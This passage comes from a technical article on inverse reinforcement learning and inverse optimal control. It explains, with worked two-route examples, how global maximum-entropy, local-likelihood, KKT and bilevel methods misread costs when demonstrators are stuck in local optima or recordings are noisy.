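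When the robot's list contained no path worse than the one she took, the reversal was complete, and the robot concluded that she wanted both more lava and more steps. Ziebart and colleagues shortened their list for speed, comparing each taxi trip only with other reasonably good paths. This is harmless if drivers choose well, but if they are trapped in local optima, it can make the error worse by removing the paths that make their choices look sensible.

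### An aversion the demonstrator does not have

Freedman and colleagues introduce the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf, but she never notices it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Here the robot has several features to choose from, so it can explain her choice by adding a preference she doesn't have instead of reducing a weight.

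The same thing happens in the two-route example if we add one feature. Suppose a full coffee cup stands beside the short route, and the observer allows for the possibility that the demonstrator dislikes passing it:

cost = w × (length + x²/2) + v × (1 if the trajectory passes the cup, otherwise 0)

The demonstrator's true v is zero.

The observer now has two amounts to match. The gradient for v is zero when the model's probability of passing the cup equals the share of demonstrations that pass it. Once this is so, the average length matches automatically, which leaves only the deviations to determine w. Their average of 0.05 gives 0.5/w = 0.05, so w = 10, the correct value. The weight v then has to account for the whole choice of route. The model's odds in favour of the long route are exp(v − 0.4w), so if a share q of the demonstrations take it,

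v = 4 + log(q / (1 − q))

With 80% on the long route, v is 4 + 1.39 ≈ 5.4. The 4 cancels the long route's extra cost, and the 1.39 raises the odds of taking it from even to 4 to 1. With 20% on the long route, v is still 2.6. It is zero only when the share is 1.8%, which is what the model predicts from ordinary slips.

This fit looks much better than the one with w alone. It exactly reproduces the share of demonstrations on each route and the spread within each route, so an observer who checks his model against the recordings will find nothing wrong. More detailed recordings don't help, because v doesn't depend on how many kinds of deviation there are. Any other feature found only on the short route would have worked as well as the cup, and if there are several, the recordings don't show how to divide the 5.4 among them.

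### From an aversion to a prohibition

If every demonstration takes the long route, log(q / (1 − q)) is infinite and v has no best value. Each increase in v makes the recordings slightly more probable, so a fitting program will keep raising v until something stops it. Statisticians know this problem from exponential families, the wider class of models that includes maximum entropy. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (2009) treats the general case, in which the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist in the conventional sense and one has to look for it in a limiting model.

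The usual remedy is regularization, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log likelihood. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 × v². With 10 demonstrations, all on the long route, the best fit has v ≈ 5.6 and w ≈ 6.9. With 100 demonstrations v rises to 8.5, and with 1,000 it reaches 10.8, while w rises back towards 10. The penalty keeps v finite, but v still depends on the penalty strength the observer chose and the number of demonstrations he recorded.

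One can also accept the limit and conclude that the short route is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019) do this deliberately in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts from a known cost and looks for places, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid. Each such constraint removes trajectories from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable, so the best constraint removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

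Prohibiting the short route in the two-route example would remove 98.2% of the probability and make each demonstration about 56 times as probable. The method stops adding constraints when the average log likelihood improves by less than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1. This prohibition would improve it by 4.0. A single demonstration on the short route would keep the method from prohibiting that route, because every demonstration must respect the constraints it adds.

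Without some restriction, the best-fitting set of constraints bans everything the demonstrators didn't do, so Scobee and Sastry limited the method to simple constraints, added one at a time. They tested it on 16 people walking across a room, using a cost learned from walks with nothing in the way. From walks around an obstacle on the floor, the method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also prohibited three squares of floor that were free.

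The reasoning was sound in that case because the obstacle was real, and people would have gone straight across if they could. With a demonstrator trapped in a local optimum, the same reasoning would lead us to infer an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the recordings alone can look identical in the two cases.

### In a new scene

Observers usually want a cost so that they can use it elsewhere. Suppose a robot has learned w = 10 and v = 5.4 from the demonstrator that took the long route 80% of the time. It must now choose between a route of length 1.0 that passes a cup and a route of length 1.5 that does not. Under the fitted cost, the first route costs 15.4 and the second 15, so the robot takes the second. Under the demonstrator's own cost, the routes cost 10 and 15, so the robot has taken a route with a 50% higher cost to avoid a cup that the demonstrator didn't mind.

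The detour is also longer than any in the recordings. The demonstrator never went more than 0.4 out of its way, but a v of 5.4 offsets 0.54 of extra length. The difference comes from the extra 1.39 that the observer needed to get odds of 4 to 1. A model in which the demonstrator compares routes can explain consistent behaviour only by a strong preference. The more reliably the demonstrator repeats its mistake, therefore, the larger the detour a robot will make to copy it.

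How much this matters depends on the new scene. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 simulations in which a robot wrongly assumed that a person had considered a better option, in addition to those she really had considered. In at least half, the robot lost nothing compared with one that knew her true options, because the error in the reward was too small to change its plan. The average loss was 0.23 and the largest 1.64, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2. In some cases the wrong assumption helped by chance. They drew the options at random, so the simulations show what can happen but are a poor guide to how often it happens with people.

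### Why more demonstrations do not help

More data usually brings an estimate closer to the truth, but only if the model allows for the truth. When the model is wrong, the estimate settles on the member of the model family closest to the real distribution, according to Stanford lecture notes on maximum likelihood. The closest member is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log of the ratio between the real probability of an observation and the model's.

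No value of w in the two-route example describes a demonstrator that is precise and always takes the long route, so the estimate settles on 1.6. Each demonstration multiplies the observer's odds in favor of 1.6 over 10 by about 12, and ten demonstrations multiply them by nearly 50 billion. More demonstrations remove the chance errors but leave the observer confident of a wrong answer, a failure that Levine and Koltun also observed in simulation.

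Adding better demonstrators does not necessarily correct the estimate. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove this using an example with two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and the others always take the worse one. The observer knows in advance who is unreliable and assumes that their choices are more random. Even so, if there are enough unreliable demonstrators, every maximum entropy estimate ranks the worse action higher. For instance, if the observer assumes a reward sensitivity of 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each of the others, their proof implies that 27 unreliable demonstrators are enough to make the estimated preference for the worse action half as strong as the reward scale permits.

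Kim and colleagues propose a different approach, in which the observer states how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour might be and keeps every reward compatible with that limit. A demonstrator with a generous limit rules out very few rewards, so even a large number of them can't override a good demonstrator. However, the observer has to supply the limits. To keep the true cost in the two-route example, the observer would have to allow for a demonstrator whose cost is 4 above the optimum, which would require already knowing about the possible trap.

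### When the error is small

The error disappears if there is no other local optimum to miss, as when the cost and the set of permissible trajectories are both convex. Without the short route in the two-route example, the observer solves 0.5/w = 0.05 and gets w = 10.

With several routes, the error is small as long as traps are no more common than the slips the model predicts. In the example, the error is zero when 1.8% of movements take the long route. If none do, the estimate of w is slightly too high, at about 11, because the model predicts a few slips and none occur.

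*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more general condition. It measures the observer's error about behaviour as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people do and what the model predicts at the true reward. The expected squared error in the reward weights is at most a constant times this divergence, provided that both the real behaviour and the model are strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The paper also tested this relationship with simulated biases and with a model of how ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and found that better models of the person gave better estimates of the reward.

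Their result is reassuring only when the model is nearly right. If we treat each trajectory in the two-route example as a single choice, the divergence is 0.02 when 5% of movements take the long route, 0.32 when 20% do, and 4.0 when all do. At 4.0, the bound permits a large error. Hong and colleagues prove that, without the log-concavity condition, even an arbitrarily small mistake about behaviour can produce a large error in the reward when actions are continuous, although their proof uses a demonstrator constructed so that its bias falls exactly on the recorded actions.

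A small difference in length between the routes gives only limited protection against misreading the cost. Suppose the long route is only 7% longer, about the most that habit could offset in the main obstacle experiment of Warburton and colleagues. At w = 10, the model predicts that a third of movements will take the long route. If all of them take it, the estimate of w from effective length alone is still only 5.5.

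### When the demonstrator really did compare

A global likelihood can still be a good method. If the demonstrator considered the short route and rejected it, then v reflects a real aversion, and the choice of route is the best evidence for it. In the example it is the only evidence, because passing the cup adds the same amount to the cost of every trajectory on the short route, so it doesn't affect how the demonstrator moves once it has chosen a route.

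The choice of route also helps an observer estimate w. Suppose a demonstrator with w = 10 compares routes and does not care about the cup. After 100 movements, the estimate of w will typically be off by about 1.4 if the observer uses only deviations within a route, and by about 1.1 if the observer also uses the choice of route. With the choice of route included, 64 movements give the same accuracy as 100 without it. Levine and Koltun, whose own method ignores other routes, acknowledge that methods assuming global optimality can learn more from each example when that assumption is true.

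In some tasks, the demonstrator probably did consider the routes not taken. The taxi drivers whom Ziebart and colleagues recorded knew the city and chose among many roads every day. The researchers fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. On average, the predicted path shared 78.8% of its distance with the path the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest path. The learned weights therefore carried over to other trips, as real preferences should. This test is not conclusive, because the same 25 drivers supplied all the trips and could have repeated their habits in both sets.

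In robot manipulation, the choice of route can be the main thing a person wants to teach. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, argue that people usually object to a planned motion's coarse features, such as the side from which the arm approaches an object, and seldom to its fine details. They had people guide a robot arm through several tasks, including carrying a cup of water without passing over a laptop. To compare routes, they covered the space of arm positions with a network of 210,000 points and fitted the maximum entropy model to paths through it.

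A standard planner that only avoided obstacles spent 17.3% of its trajectory above electronic objects. With the learned cost, the best version of Byravan and colleagues' method reduced this to 1.2%, slightly below the 2.1% in the human demonstrations. The learned aversion to the laptop has the same mathematical form as the false aversion to the coffee cup, but it was correct because the experimenters had asked people to avoid the laptop. When the team instead tried to learn the cost by matching the features of locally optimized motions, the weights did not converge.

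## How a local likelihood avoids the error

In the two-route example, the maximum entropy model's only error is about which route a trapped demonstrator takes. It correctly describes how the demonstrator deviates within that route, so an observer who ignores the choice of route and fits w to the deviations alone will estimate it correctly.

A local likelihood avoids the error without a list of the routes, because it estimates the partition function Z using only the neighbourhood of the demonstration. Levine and Koltun developed such a method for continuous movements. It assumes only that the demonstrator optimizes its actions locally, not that it plans across all routes. This is a weaker assumption than global optimality, since every global optimum is also a local one.

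### What the neighbourhood of a path reveals

Suppose someone reaches round the right of the vase and stays 5 cm away from it. The observer thinks her cost has two features, the length of the path and its closeness to the vase. If she passed slightly nearer, the length would fall by 2 units and the closeness would rise by 1. If her path is the best on the right, neither this change nor the opposite one can lower her cost, so the two effects must cancel. The observer can therefore infer that the weight on closeness is twice the weight on length without considering the path round the left.

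A local likelihood uses both the balance and the variability of her reaches. The balance gives only the ratio of the weights. We infer their overall size from the variability, because in the maximum entropy model people rarely make deviations that greatly increase the cost. If her reaches vary little, the cost must rise steeply on either side of her usual path.

### The derivation

Levine and Koltun work with rewards instead of costs. Let u be the list of all the actions in the demonstration, such as the forces on the arm at each moment, and let r(u) be the total reward of the resulting trajectory. The maximum entropy model is then

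P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

where ũ stands for every list of actions the demonstrator could have chosen. The integral is Z.

The first step is to approximate the reward of the alternatives by a second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration. If δ = ũ − u is the difference between an alternative and the demonstration,

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the total reward changes with each action. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves.

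When we put this into the model, exp(r(u)) appears both above and below the line and cancels:

P(u) ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ) dδ

The true reward has a peak on each route, but the quadratic approximation has at most one, near the demonstration. The path round the other side of the vase therefore adds nothing to this integral, no matter how high its reward.

To evaluate the integral, we complete the square:

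gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ = −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g)

If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of the last term is a bell curve centred on δ = −H⁻¹g. Its integral is (2π)^(d/2) / √det(−H), where d is the number of actions. Taking logarithms gives

log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

Statisticians call this a Laplace approximation. The final formula in Levine and Koltun's paper omits the minus sign inside the determinant, although the preceding line of their derivation includes it.

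The first term measures how close the demonstration is to a peak. It is zero when the gradient is zero and negative otherwise. Its size estimates, from the slope and curvature, how much reward the demonstrator could have gained by moving to the top of the nearby peak. The second term measures how sharp the peak is. It grows as H becomes more negative, so small changes to the path lose more reward. The third term does not depend on the weights.

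When the observer scales up the weights, the first two terms change in opposite directions. Doubling every weight doubles the loss from an imperfect path, which makes the first term more negative, but it also raises the second term by (d/2) log 2. The best-fitting scale for the weights depends on how far the recorded paths are from the peak.

### The same answer on both routes

In the two-route example the reward is −w × (length + x²/2), and x is the only thing that a small change can alter. The gradient is −wx and the Hessian is −w, so the formula becomes

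log P = −wx²/2 + ½ log w + constant

Length does not appear in the local likelihood because it is the same for every trajectory on a route and so has no slope or curvature in x. To find the best w, we average over the demonstrations and set the derivative to zero, which gives 1/(2w) = 0.05, so w = 10. The global likelihood gave 1.6 for the same recordings, in which the demonstrator always took the long route. The local estimate is 10 whether the demonstrator takes the long route always, half the time or never.

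The weight v on passing the coffee cup drops out in the same way, so a local likelihood can't produce the false aversion of 5.4. It couldn't detect a real aversion either.

The estimate of w still depends on what causes the variation in x. If the camera adds an error that also has a variance of 0.1, the recorded deviations have a variance of 0.2 and the estimate falls to 5. The estimate would instead grow without limit if every recorded movement were exactly the best on its route, because there would be no variation. Neither problem is caused by the route, and a global likelihood would have both.

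### When the first guess puts the path in a valley

The formula requires the reward to curve downwards around the demonstration. If the observer starts with poor weights, the reward may curve upwards instead, as it does in the two-route example when the first guess for w is negative. With w = −3, det(−H) is −3, which has no real logarithm, so the observer can't calculate the likelihood.

Levine and Koltun avoid this problem by adding a temporary feature to the reward. Its gradient is zero and its Hessian is minus the identity matrix, so it adds equal downward curvature in every direction without changing the reward's slope. They double its weight until the reward curves downwards in every direction around every demonstration. In the example, a starting weight of 1 is too small, and so is 2, but 4 makes −H equal to −3 + 4 = 1, so the search for better weights can begin.

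The temporary feature isn't part of the demonstrator's reward, so its weight has to return to zero by the end. Levine and Koltun found that forcing it down too fast made the calculation unstable. They instead ran a series of optimizations that penalized the weight, and increased the penalty tenfold whenever the weight had failed to shrink. In the example, once the temporary weight reaches zero, the formula has a value only when w is positive, and the search can settle on 10.

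### The navigation test

Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated task in which the demonstrator takes steps across a plane. The reward had one peak in the centre and four pits around it, plus a penalty on the square of each step's size. The learning methods estimated this reward by finding weights for 25 evenly spaced bell-shaped features and the squared step size.

The researchers produced two kinds of demonstrations. To make the globally optimal ones, they divided the plane into a grid, solved the task on it and then refined the path. To make the locally optimal ones, they started from random actions and improved them until no small change helped. They ran the test with increasing numbers of demonstrations and repeated it eight times from new random starting positions.

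To score a learned reward, they chose 32 new starting positions and computed the globally optimal path from each, once under the learned reward and once under the true one. The score was the true reward lost by following the first path instead of the second. This is a demanding test for a method trained on local optima, because a learned reward that fits the demonstrations but is wrong elsewhere on the plane will lead to poor global paths.

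The local method converged to the correct behaviour with both kinds of demonstration. The maximum entropy method, which used a grid to compute Z, did not converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. A variant of the local method that could learn nonlinear rewards also succeeded but needed more demonstrations, because the 25 features already suited the true reward well.

The maximum entropy method also forced continuous movements onto a grid, which Levine and Koltun say introduced discretization error. They attribute the method's larger losses in a separate test to this error. That test used a two-jointed robot arm, and all the demonstrations were globally optimal. Some of the difference in the navigation test may therefore come from the grid rather than from how the two methods treat other routes.

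The better evidence is the comparison between the two kinds of demonstration within the maximum entropy method, since both used a grid. Levine and Koltun attribute the method's failure on local optima to its assumption of global optimality. A test of a global likelihood without a grid would have been more conclusive. The global likelihood still goes wrong in the two-route example, which has no grid, so the error doesn't require discretization. But we can't tell from that example how much of the measured loss came from discretization and how much from the assumption of global optimality.

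### Driving and running

For a more realistic test, Levine and Koltun used sixteen 13-second recordings of people in a driving simulator, who drove in an aggressive, evasive or tailgating style. The learned rewards reproduced the first two styles well. The aggressive human driver averaged 158.2 km/h and the learned one 158.1, while the evasive human driver averaged 149.5 km/h and the learned one 150.1. The learned tailgater was slower than the human one, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3. Because no one knows a human driver's true reward, this test shows that the method can imitate a style, but not that it recovers the right weights from a demonstrator stuck in a local optimum.

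Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, used the same likelihood to learn a reward for running from motion capture of a person. Their simulated body had 29 degrees of freedom, far too many for a grid. The learned reward produced a run with a speed and stride similar to the person's. When pushed hard from the side, the simulated runner took a large sideways step and recovered under the learned reward, but tumbled under a simple hand-written reward for balance, speed and low effort.

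Park and Levine suggest that the learned reward also helped the optimizer avoid poor local optima. This would make sense, because the likelihood favours rewards with a sharp peak at the demonstration. It also means that a robot could reproduce the demonstrator's route for a reason unrelated to the demonstrator's preferences. Park and Levine call these results preliminary.

### Paths that press against an obstacle

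Levine and Koltun's formula does not account for hard constraints. The shortest path around a solid vase lies against its surface, and the hand could shorten the path further only by passing through the vase. The gradient at the best path is therefore not zero, so an observer who uses the formula without allowing for the vase will treat the path as imperfect and underestimate how much length matters.

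The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, deal with this. They extend the rule that the slope is zero at an optimum to problems with constraints. At a locally optimal path,

slope of the cost + multiplier × slope of the constraint = 0

with one multiplier for each constraint. If we write the constraint as a quantity that must not rise above zero, such as how far the hand has gone into the vase, the multiplier can't be negative. We can think of it as the force with which the vase pushes back. It is zero if the path doesn't touch the vase. The conditions hold at every local optimum, apart from some degenerate cases, so a trapped demonstrator satisfies them under its own cost just as well as one that found the best route.

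Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, used the conditions to infer costs. For any choice of weights and multipliers, the observer can calculate a residual, which measures how far the recorded behaviour is from satisfying the conditions. He picks the weights and multipliers that make the residual smallest. The residual is linear in both, so the fitting problem is convex and has no poor local optima of its own. The observer also never has to compute the best trajectory for a candidate cost.

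Here too the observer has to rule out setting all the weights to zero. He can fix a weight he already knows, as Keshavarz and colleagues do, or require the weights to add up to one.

Keshavarz and colleagues designed the method for convex problems, such as inferring what shoppers value from what they buy at different prices. In a convex problem, every local optimum is global, and any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global optimum. Robotics researchers then applied the method to movements, where the conditions are necessary for a local optimum but don't guarantee one.

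Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017), in *Inverse KKT*, fitted cost weights to demonstrations to teach robots to slide boxes and open doors. They squared the residual and summed it over the demonstrations. For any given weights, they could calculate the best multipliers directly, which removed the part of the slope that the constraints could balance. This left a quadratic function of the weights, which a computer can minimize quickly and reliably. In the box task, fitting took 49 seconds and produced motions closer to the demonstrations than a method that solved the control problem again for each guess at the weights, which took almost two hours.

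They also compared the KKT method with Levine and Koltun's local likelihood on a small problem in which a point had to touch a line on the way to its goal. After four training examples, the total error on eight new ones was 0.47 for the KKT method and 0.65 for the local likelihood. On the training examples, the KKT method had the larger error, 0.027 against 0.015. The main difference was that the KKT method could require the point to touch the line, while the local likelihood could only penalize missing it, which left a gap of about 0.001.

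The approach also works on recordings of people. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018), three people held one end of a jointed object while a robot moved it to new positions. The researchers fitted a cost along with limits on shoulder movement. The fitted models predicted the arm movements well, although each person needed a separate one.

KKT conditions can also help an observer infer constraints. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* uses them because, it argues, it can be unreasonable to expect people to give nearly globally optimal demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry's method, in contrast, can infer an obstacle just because nobody took a shorter route.

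### A zero slope is not enough

The slope of the cost is zero at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill and at a saddle point, where the cost rises in some directions and falls in others. A method that checks only the slope can therefore accept a cost under which the demonstration is the worst path in its neighbourhood.

Suppose someone walks straight across the middle of a rug because she doesn't mind stepping on it. Let y be her sideways distance from the straight line. The observer knows that straying from the line adds 10 × y²/2 to her cost, and he wants to know whether she also dislikes the rug. Near the middle, such a dislike would add c × (1 − y²/2), which is greatest at the centre and smaller to either side. The slope of the total cost is

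(10 − c) × y

On the straight line y is zero, so the slope is zero for any c, and the recording fits a strong dislike as well as it fits no dislike. But if c is more than 10, the straight line is a bad choice, because a step to either side would lower the cost. Requiring the weights to be positive, as Englert and colleagues do, does not exclude this case.

Levine and Koltun's formula excludes any c of 10 or more. It takes the logarithm of the cost's curvature, 10 − c (−H in the formula), and that logarithm exists only if c is below 10. The second-order term therefore rejects hills and saddle points as well as setting the size of the weights.

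Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, acknowledge this weakness in their first-order method. They did not encounter it in their simulations of a two-jointed arm, and they expect human movements to lie closer to minima than to maxima, which should help guide the search. However, their arm had no obstacle to avoid, and most of the costs they considered were convex. Obstacles make saddle points more likely, because a path over the middle of a soft obstacle can be stationary while there is a better path on either side.

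### Why noise causes a systematic error

If the walker on the rug wobbles a little, y is no longer exactly zero, and the squared residual is (10 − c)² × y². The observer can reduce it to zero by choosing c = 10. He concludes that she dislikes the rug, with a weight that makes the cost completely flat, so that every path near the middle is equally good. Any amount of wobble leads to this answer, so more recordings don't correct it.

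The local likelihood for the same recordings is ½ log(10 − c) − (10 − c) × y²/2, plus a constant. If her wobble has a variance of 0.1, this is greatest at c = 0, the correct value. The logarithm prevents the flat solution because she would wander widely under a flat cost, and she doesn't. Englert and colleagues point out that their own loss resembles the first term of Levine and Koltun's formula, but their loss leaves out the curvature, so it lacks this protection against flat costs.

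The rug is an extreme case, because even perfect recordings would leave c completely undetermined. But Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that the problem is general. They showed that when the recordings are noisy, the method of Keshavarz and colleagues is inconsistent, meaning that its estimate need not approach the true cost as the amount of data grows. This is so even if the true cost is among the candidates and the demonstrator's problem is convex. The method's predictions need not approach the best possible ones either.

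They explain that the method minimizes the wrong kind of error. Noise shifts the recorded decisions, but the method measures how suboptimal they look under a candidate cost. A small shift may look highly suboptimal under a steep cost and nearly optimal under a flat one, so the fit favours flat costs. Aswani and colleagues proposed minimizing the distance between recorded and predicted decisions instead. This approach is consistent but NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

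The errors can be large. Englert and colleagues added noise to perfect demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. Once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.00002, the learned cost no longer brought the hand within 1 cm of the target. They concluded that the method needs optimal demonstrations. Bečanović and colleagues cite similar results from *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, in which noise of 0.1 degrees in the joint angles of a two-jointed arm caused large errors in the weights.

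Constraints make the problem worse. Suppose a hand slides along the surface of the vase but the camera records it 1 mm away. Under the KKT conditions, an obstacle the hand doesn't touch exerts no force on it, so the observer has to explain the curved path with the cost alone. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) notes that a noisy recording has zero probability of lying exactly on a constraint, so the standard method effectively ignores all of them.

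They measured the effect in three simulated systems, each with a limit on the control input. The true weights were between 3 and 10. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights, with the noise as a percentage of the average control input:

| System | Standard method, 0.01% noise | Standard method, 5% noise | Standard method, 10% noise | Relaxed constraints, 5% noise | Relaxed constraints, 10% noise |
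|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.00 | 4.34 | 4.12 | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 8.60 | 8.60 | 0.86 | 1.70 |
| Car | 0.00 | 373 | 435 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

For the pendulum, the true weights were 10, 5 and 7. The figure of 8.60 is the distance between these and 10, 0 and 0, so the standard method apparently gave the last two features no weight.

The last two columns show Rickenbach and colleagues' method. It replaces each hard limit with a penalty that sets in gradually, over a range that depends on the amount of noise, so a recording slightly off the limit can still count as touching it. The method reduces the error greatly but doesn't remove it, because noise also affects the slopes it uses to estimate the weights.

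### Recent attempts at a consistent method

Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. In ordinary regression, noise affects only the outcome, and averaging removes it. The KKT method computes the slope of each feature from the noisy recording and uses these slopes as explanatory variables, so the noise doesn't average out. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) treat the problem this way in *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem* and guarantee consistency for linear systems with quadratic features and zero-mean noise. A reach round a vase doesn't meet these conditions, because the space around the vase isn't convex.

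Bečanović and colleagues accept that the recorded path isn't optimal. They search jointly for weights and a path that satisfies the first-order conditions exactly, minimizing the path's distance from the recording. In simulation, this method tolerated noise of several degrees in the joint angles and took 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.2 seconds for the classical nested-loop procedure. It recovered the path more accurately than the weights, because quite different weights sometimes produced almost the same movement. It also excludes inequality constraints, so an observer would have to represent the vase as a penalty rather than a solid object.

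Dahmani and colleagues describe the difference between the methods geometrically. Each set of weights has a trajectory that satisfies the first-order conditions, and varying the weights traces out a smooth curve or surface in the space of all trajectories. A perfect demonstration lies on this surface, and every method finds the same weights for it. A noisy demonstration lies off the surface, and each method projects it back in a different direction. Minimizing the residual can lead to a point far from the recording, while minimizing distance leads to the nearest one. On recordings of human arm movements, their version of the distance-minimizing method was at least as accurate as the classical procedure and about four times as fast, though it still solves the control problem for each set of weights it tries.

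Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, present a consistent method with a convex fitting problem for nonlinear systems. They work with the distribution of states and actions that a demonstrator produces over time, rather than with individual trajectories. The control problem is linear in this distribution, so its optimality conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, which rules out saddle points. But only a global optimum satisfies these conditions, so the method has to assume that the demonstrator found one. A demonstrator trapped in a local optimum doesn't satisfy them under its own cost, so the proof of consistency doesn't apply to it.

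## Why solvers and samples decide whether a method is global or local

In the two-route example, we can calculate the partition function exactly because there are only two routes and one kind of deviation. A real arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so a practical method compares the demonstration only with those that a solver finds or a sampler draws. These may all follow the same route, even if the method's formula covers every route.

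### Whose local optimum?

Three searches can get stuck in a local optimum. The demonstrator searches for a good movement and may settle on the long route. The observer's solver searches for the best movement under a candidate cost and may also miss a better route. The observer's fitting program searches for the best weights and may stop at a set that no small change improves, even though very different weights would fit better.

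A trapped demonstrator and a stuck fitting program are separate problems. The maximum entropy fit in the two-route example can't get stuck, but it still returns w = 1.6 when the demonstrator is trapped. With other methods, the fitting program can stop at the wrong weights even if the demonstrator found the global optimum.

### Solving the control problem again for each cost

Bilevel methods, like the classical procedure, run an inner solver for the trajectory inside an outer search for the weights. They require the recording to match the best trajectory overall only if the inner solver can find that trajectory. In that case, they demand more than the KKT methods do. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) points out that methods based on first-order conditions recover only a cost under which the recording is locally optimal, so they may not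 guarantee good performance from a controller that uses this cost.

Take the two-route example with w = 10 and a weight v on passing the coffee cup. The best short path costs 10 + v and the best long path costs 14. The demonstrator took the long route, and its true v is zero. What the observer concludes about v depends on his solver:

| Inner solver | Values of v that reproduce the long route |
|---|---|
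| Finds the best path on either route | Above 4 |
| Starts from the demonstration and makes small improvements | All |
| Starts on the short route and makes small improvements | None |

With the global solver, the observer infers an aversion that the demonstrator doesn't have. He learns nothing about v with the solver that starts from the demonstration, because even v = −100, which would make the short route better by 104, reproduces the recording perfectly. If the solver starts on the short route, the mismatch never changes, and he will probably suspect that his list of features is incomplete.

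Even with the global solver, v is hard to fit. The distance between the computed path and the recording is constant for every v below 4, drops to zero at 4 and stays zero above it. The slope is zero on both sides of the step, so it doesn't give a gradient method a direction in which to change v. Byravan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in robot planning, where the planner's solution can jump as the weights change. They argue that these jumps create local optima in the fit, which make standard gradient methods unreliable.

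The fit also does not determine how strong the aversion is, since values of 4.1 and 400 match the recording equally well. If w is unknown too, any positive w fits as long as v is more than 0.4w. The computed path is the best on its route whatever the value of w, so this kind of fit does not use the demonstrator's precision.

Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues avoid gradients in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*. Their outer search samples random sets of weights, scores each by how far the resulting motion lies from the demonstration, and shifts later samples towards the better ones. In one experiment, they taught a robot arm from 24 sketches of the path its hand should take near an obstacle. The fitted settings included the arm's tendency to circle the obstacle instead of heading directly for the goal. The fitted settings did better than random ones on held-out sketches.

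A search like this can cross the step at v = 4 because it only needs to try a value on the other side. But it still depends on the inner solver, which here improved each motion by Newton's method, a local procedure. If that solver never leaves the side it starts on, the search will not encounter a step.

### Current practice with human arm movements

Dahmani and colleagues compared two bilevel-style methods on five recordings of one person pointing at a bar. They modelled the arm with two joints and allowed seven features, including hand speed, joint acceleration, torque and power. The constraints covered the start, the end, the arm's dynamics and the limits of its joints and muscles, and there was no obstacle. The classical procedure took 100.2 seconds on average and reproduced the joint angles to within 4.4 degrees. The new method took 26.7 seconds and came within 4.2 degrees.

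The new method is faster because it uses a gradient. It differentiates the KKT conditions at the trajectory the inner solver returned to find how that trajectory would shift if the weights changed slightly. In the two-route example, the gradient with respect to v would be zero on either route, because the cup adds the same amount to every trajectory that passes it. The calculation follows one local optimum as it moves, so it can't detect when a different route comes to have a lower cost.

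This matters little when someone points at a bar with nothing in the way. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on real recordings, but it does not test what the method would infer from someone who reaches around the longer side of a vase.

Both methods identified distance from the bar as the dominant feature in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, they produced quite different weights, which Dahmani and colleagues take as a sign of several local minima in the search for weights. On another recording, both methods fitted poorly, with errors of 8.7 degrees for the new method and 19.9 for the classical one. The researchers think a feature was probably missing. A solver that had settled on a different kind of movement from the person's would also produce a poor fit, so an observer should rule that out before adding features.

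### Repeating the search from other starting points

The usual way to avoid bad weights is to start the outer search from several points. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) started a local search from each point on a grid covering the possible weights, because the starting point can influence the result in nonconvex bilevel problems. Doerr and colleagues drew their starting weights from three ranges of different sizes and repeated each fit at least four times. The quality of the fit hardly changed, and a version of the search designed to be more global did not clearly improve it.

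These checks give some confidence in the search over weights, but they can't detect a route that the inner solver always misses. If the inner solver always starts from the same straight-line guess, a thousand sets of starting weights may all lead to the same side of the obstacle. To test for this, the observer has to keep the weights fixed and run the inner solver from a starting guess on each side.

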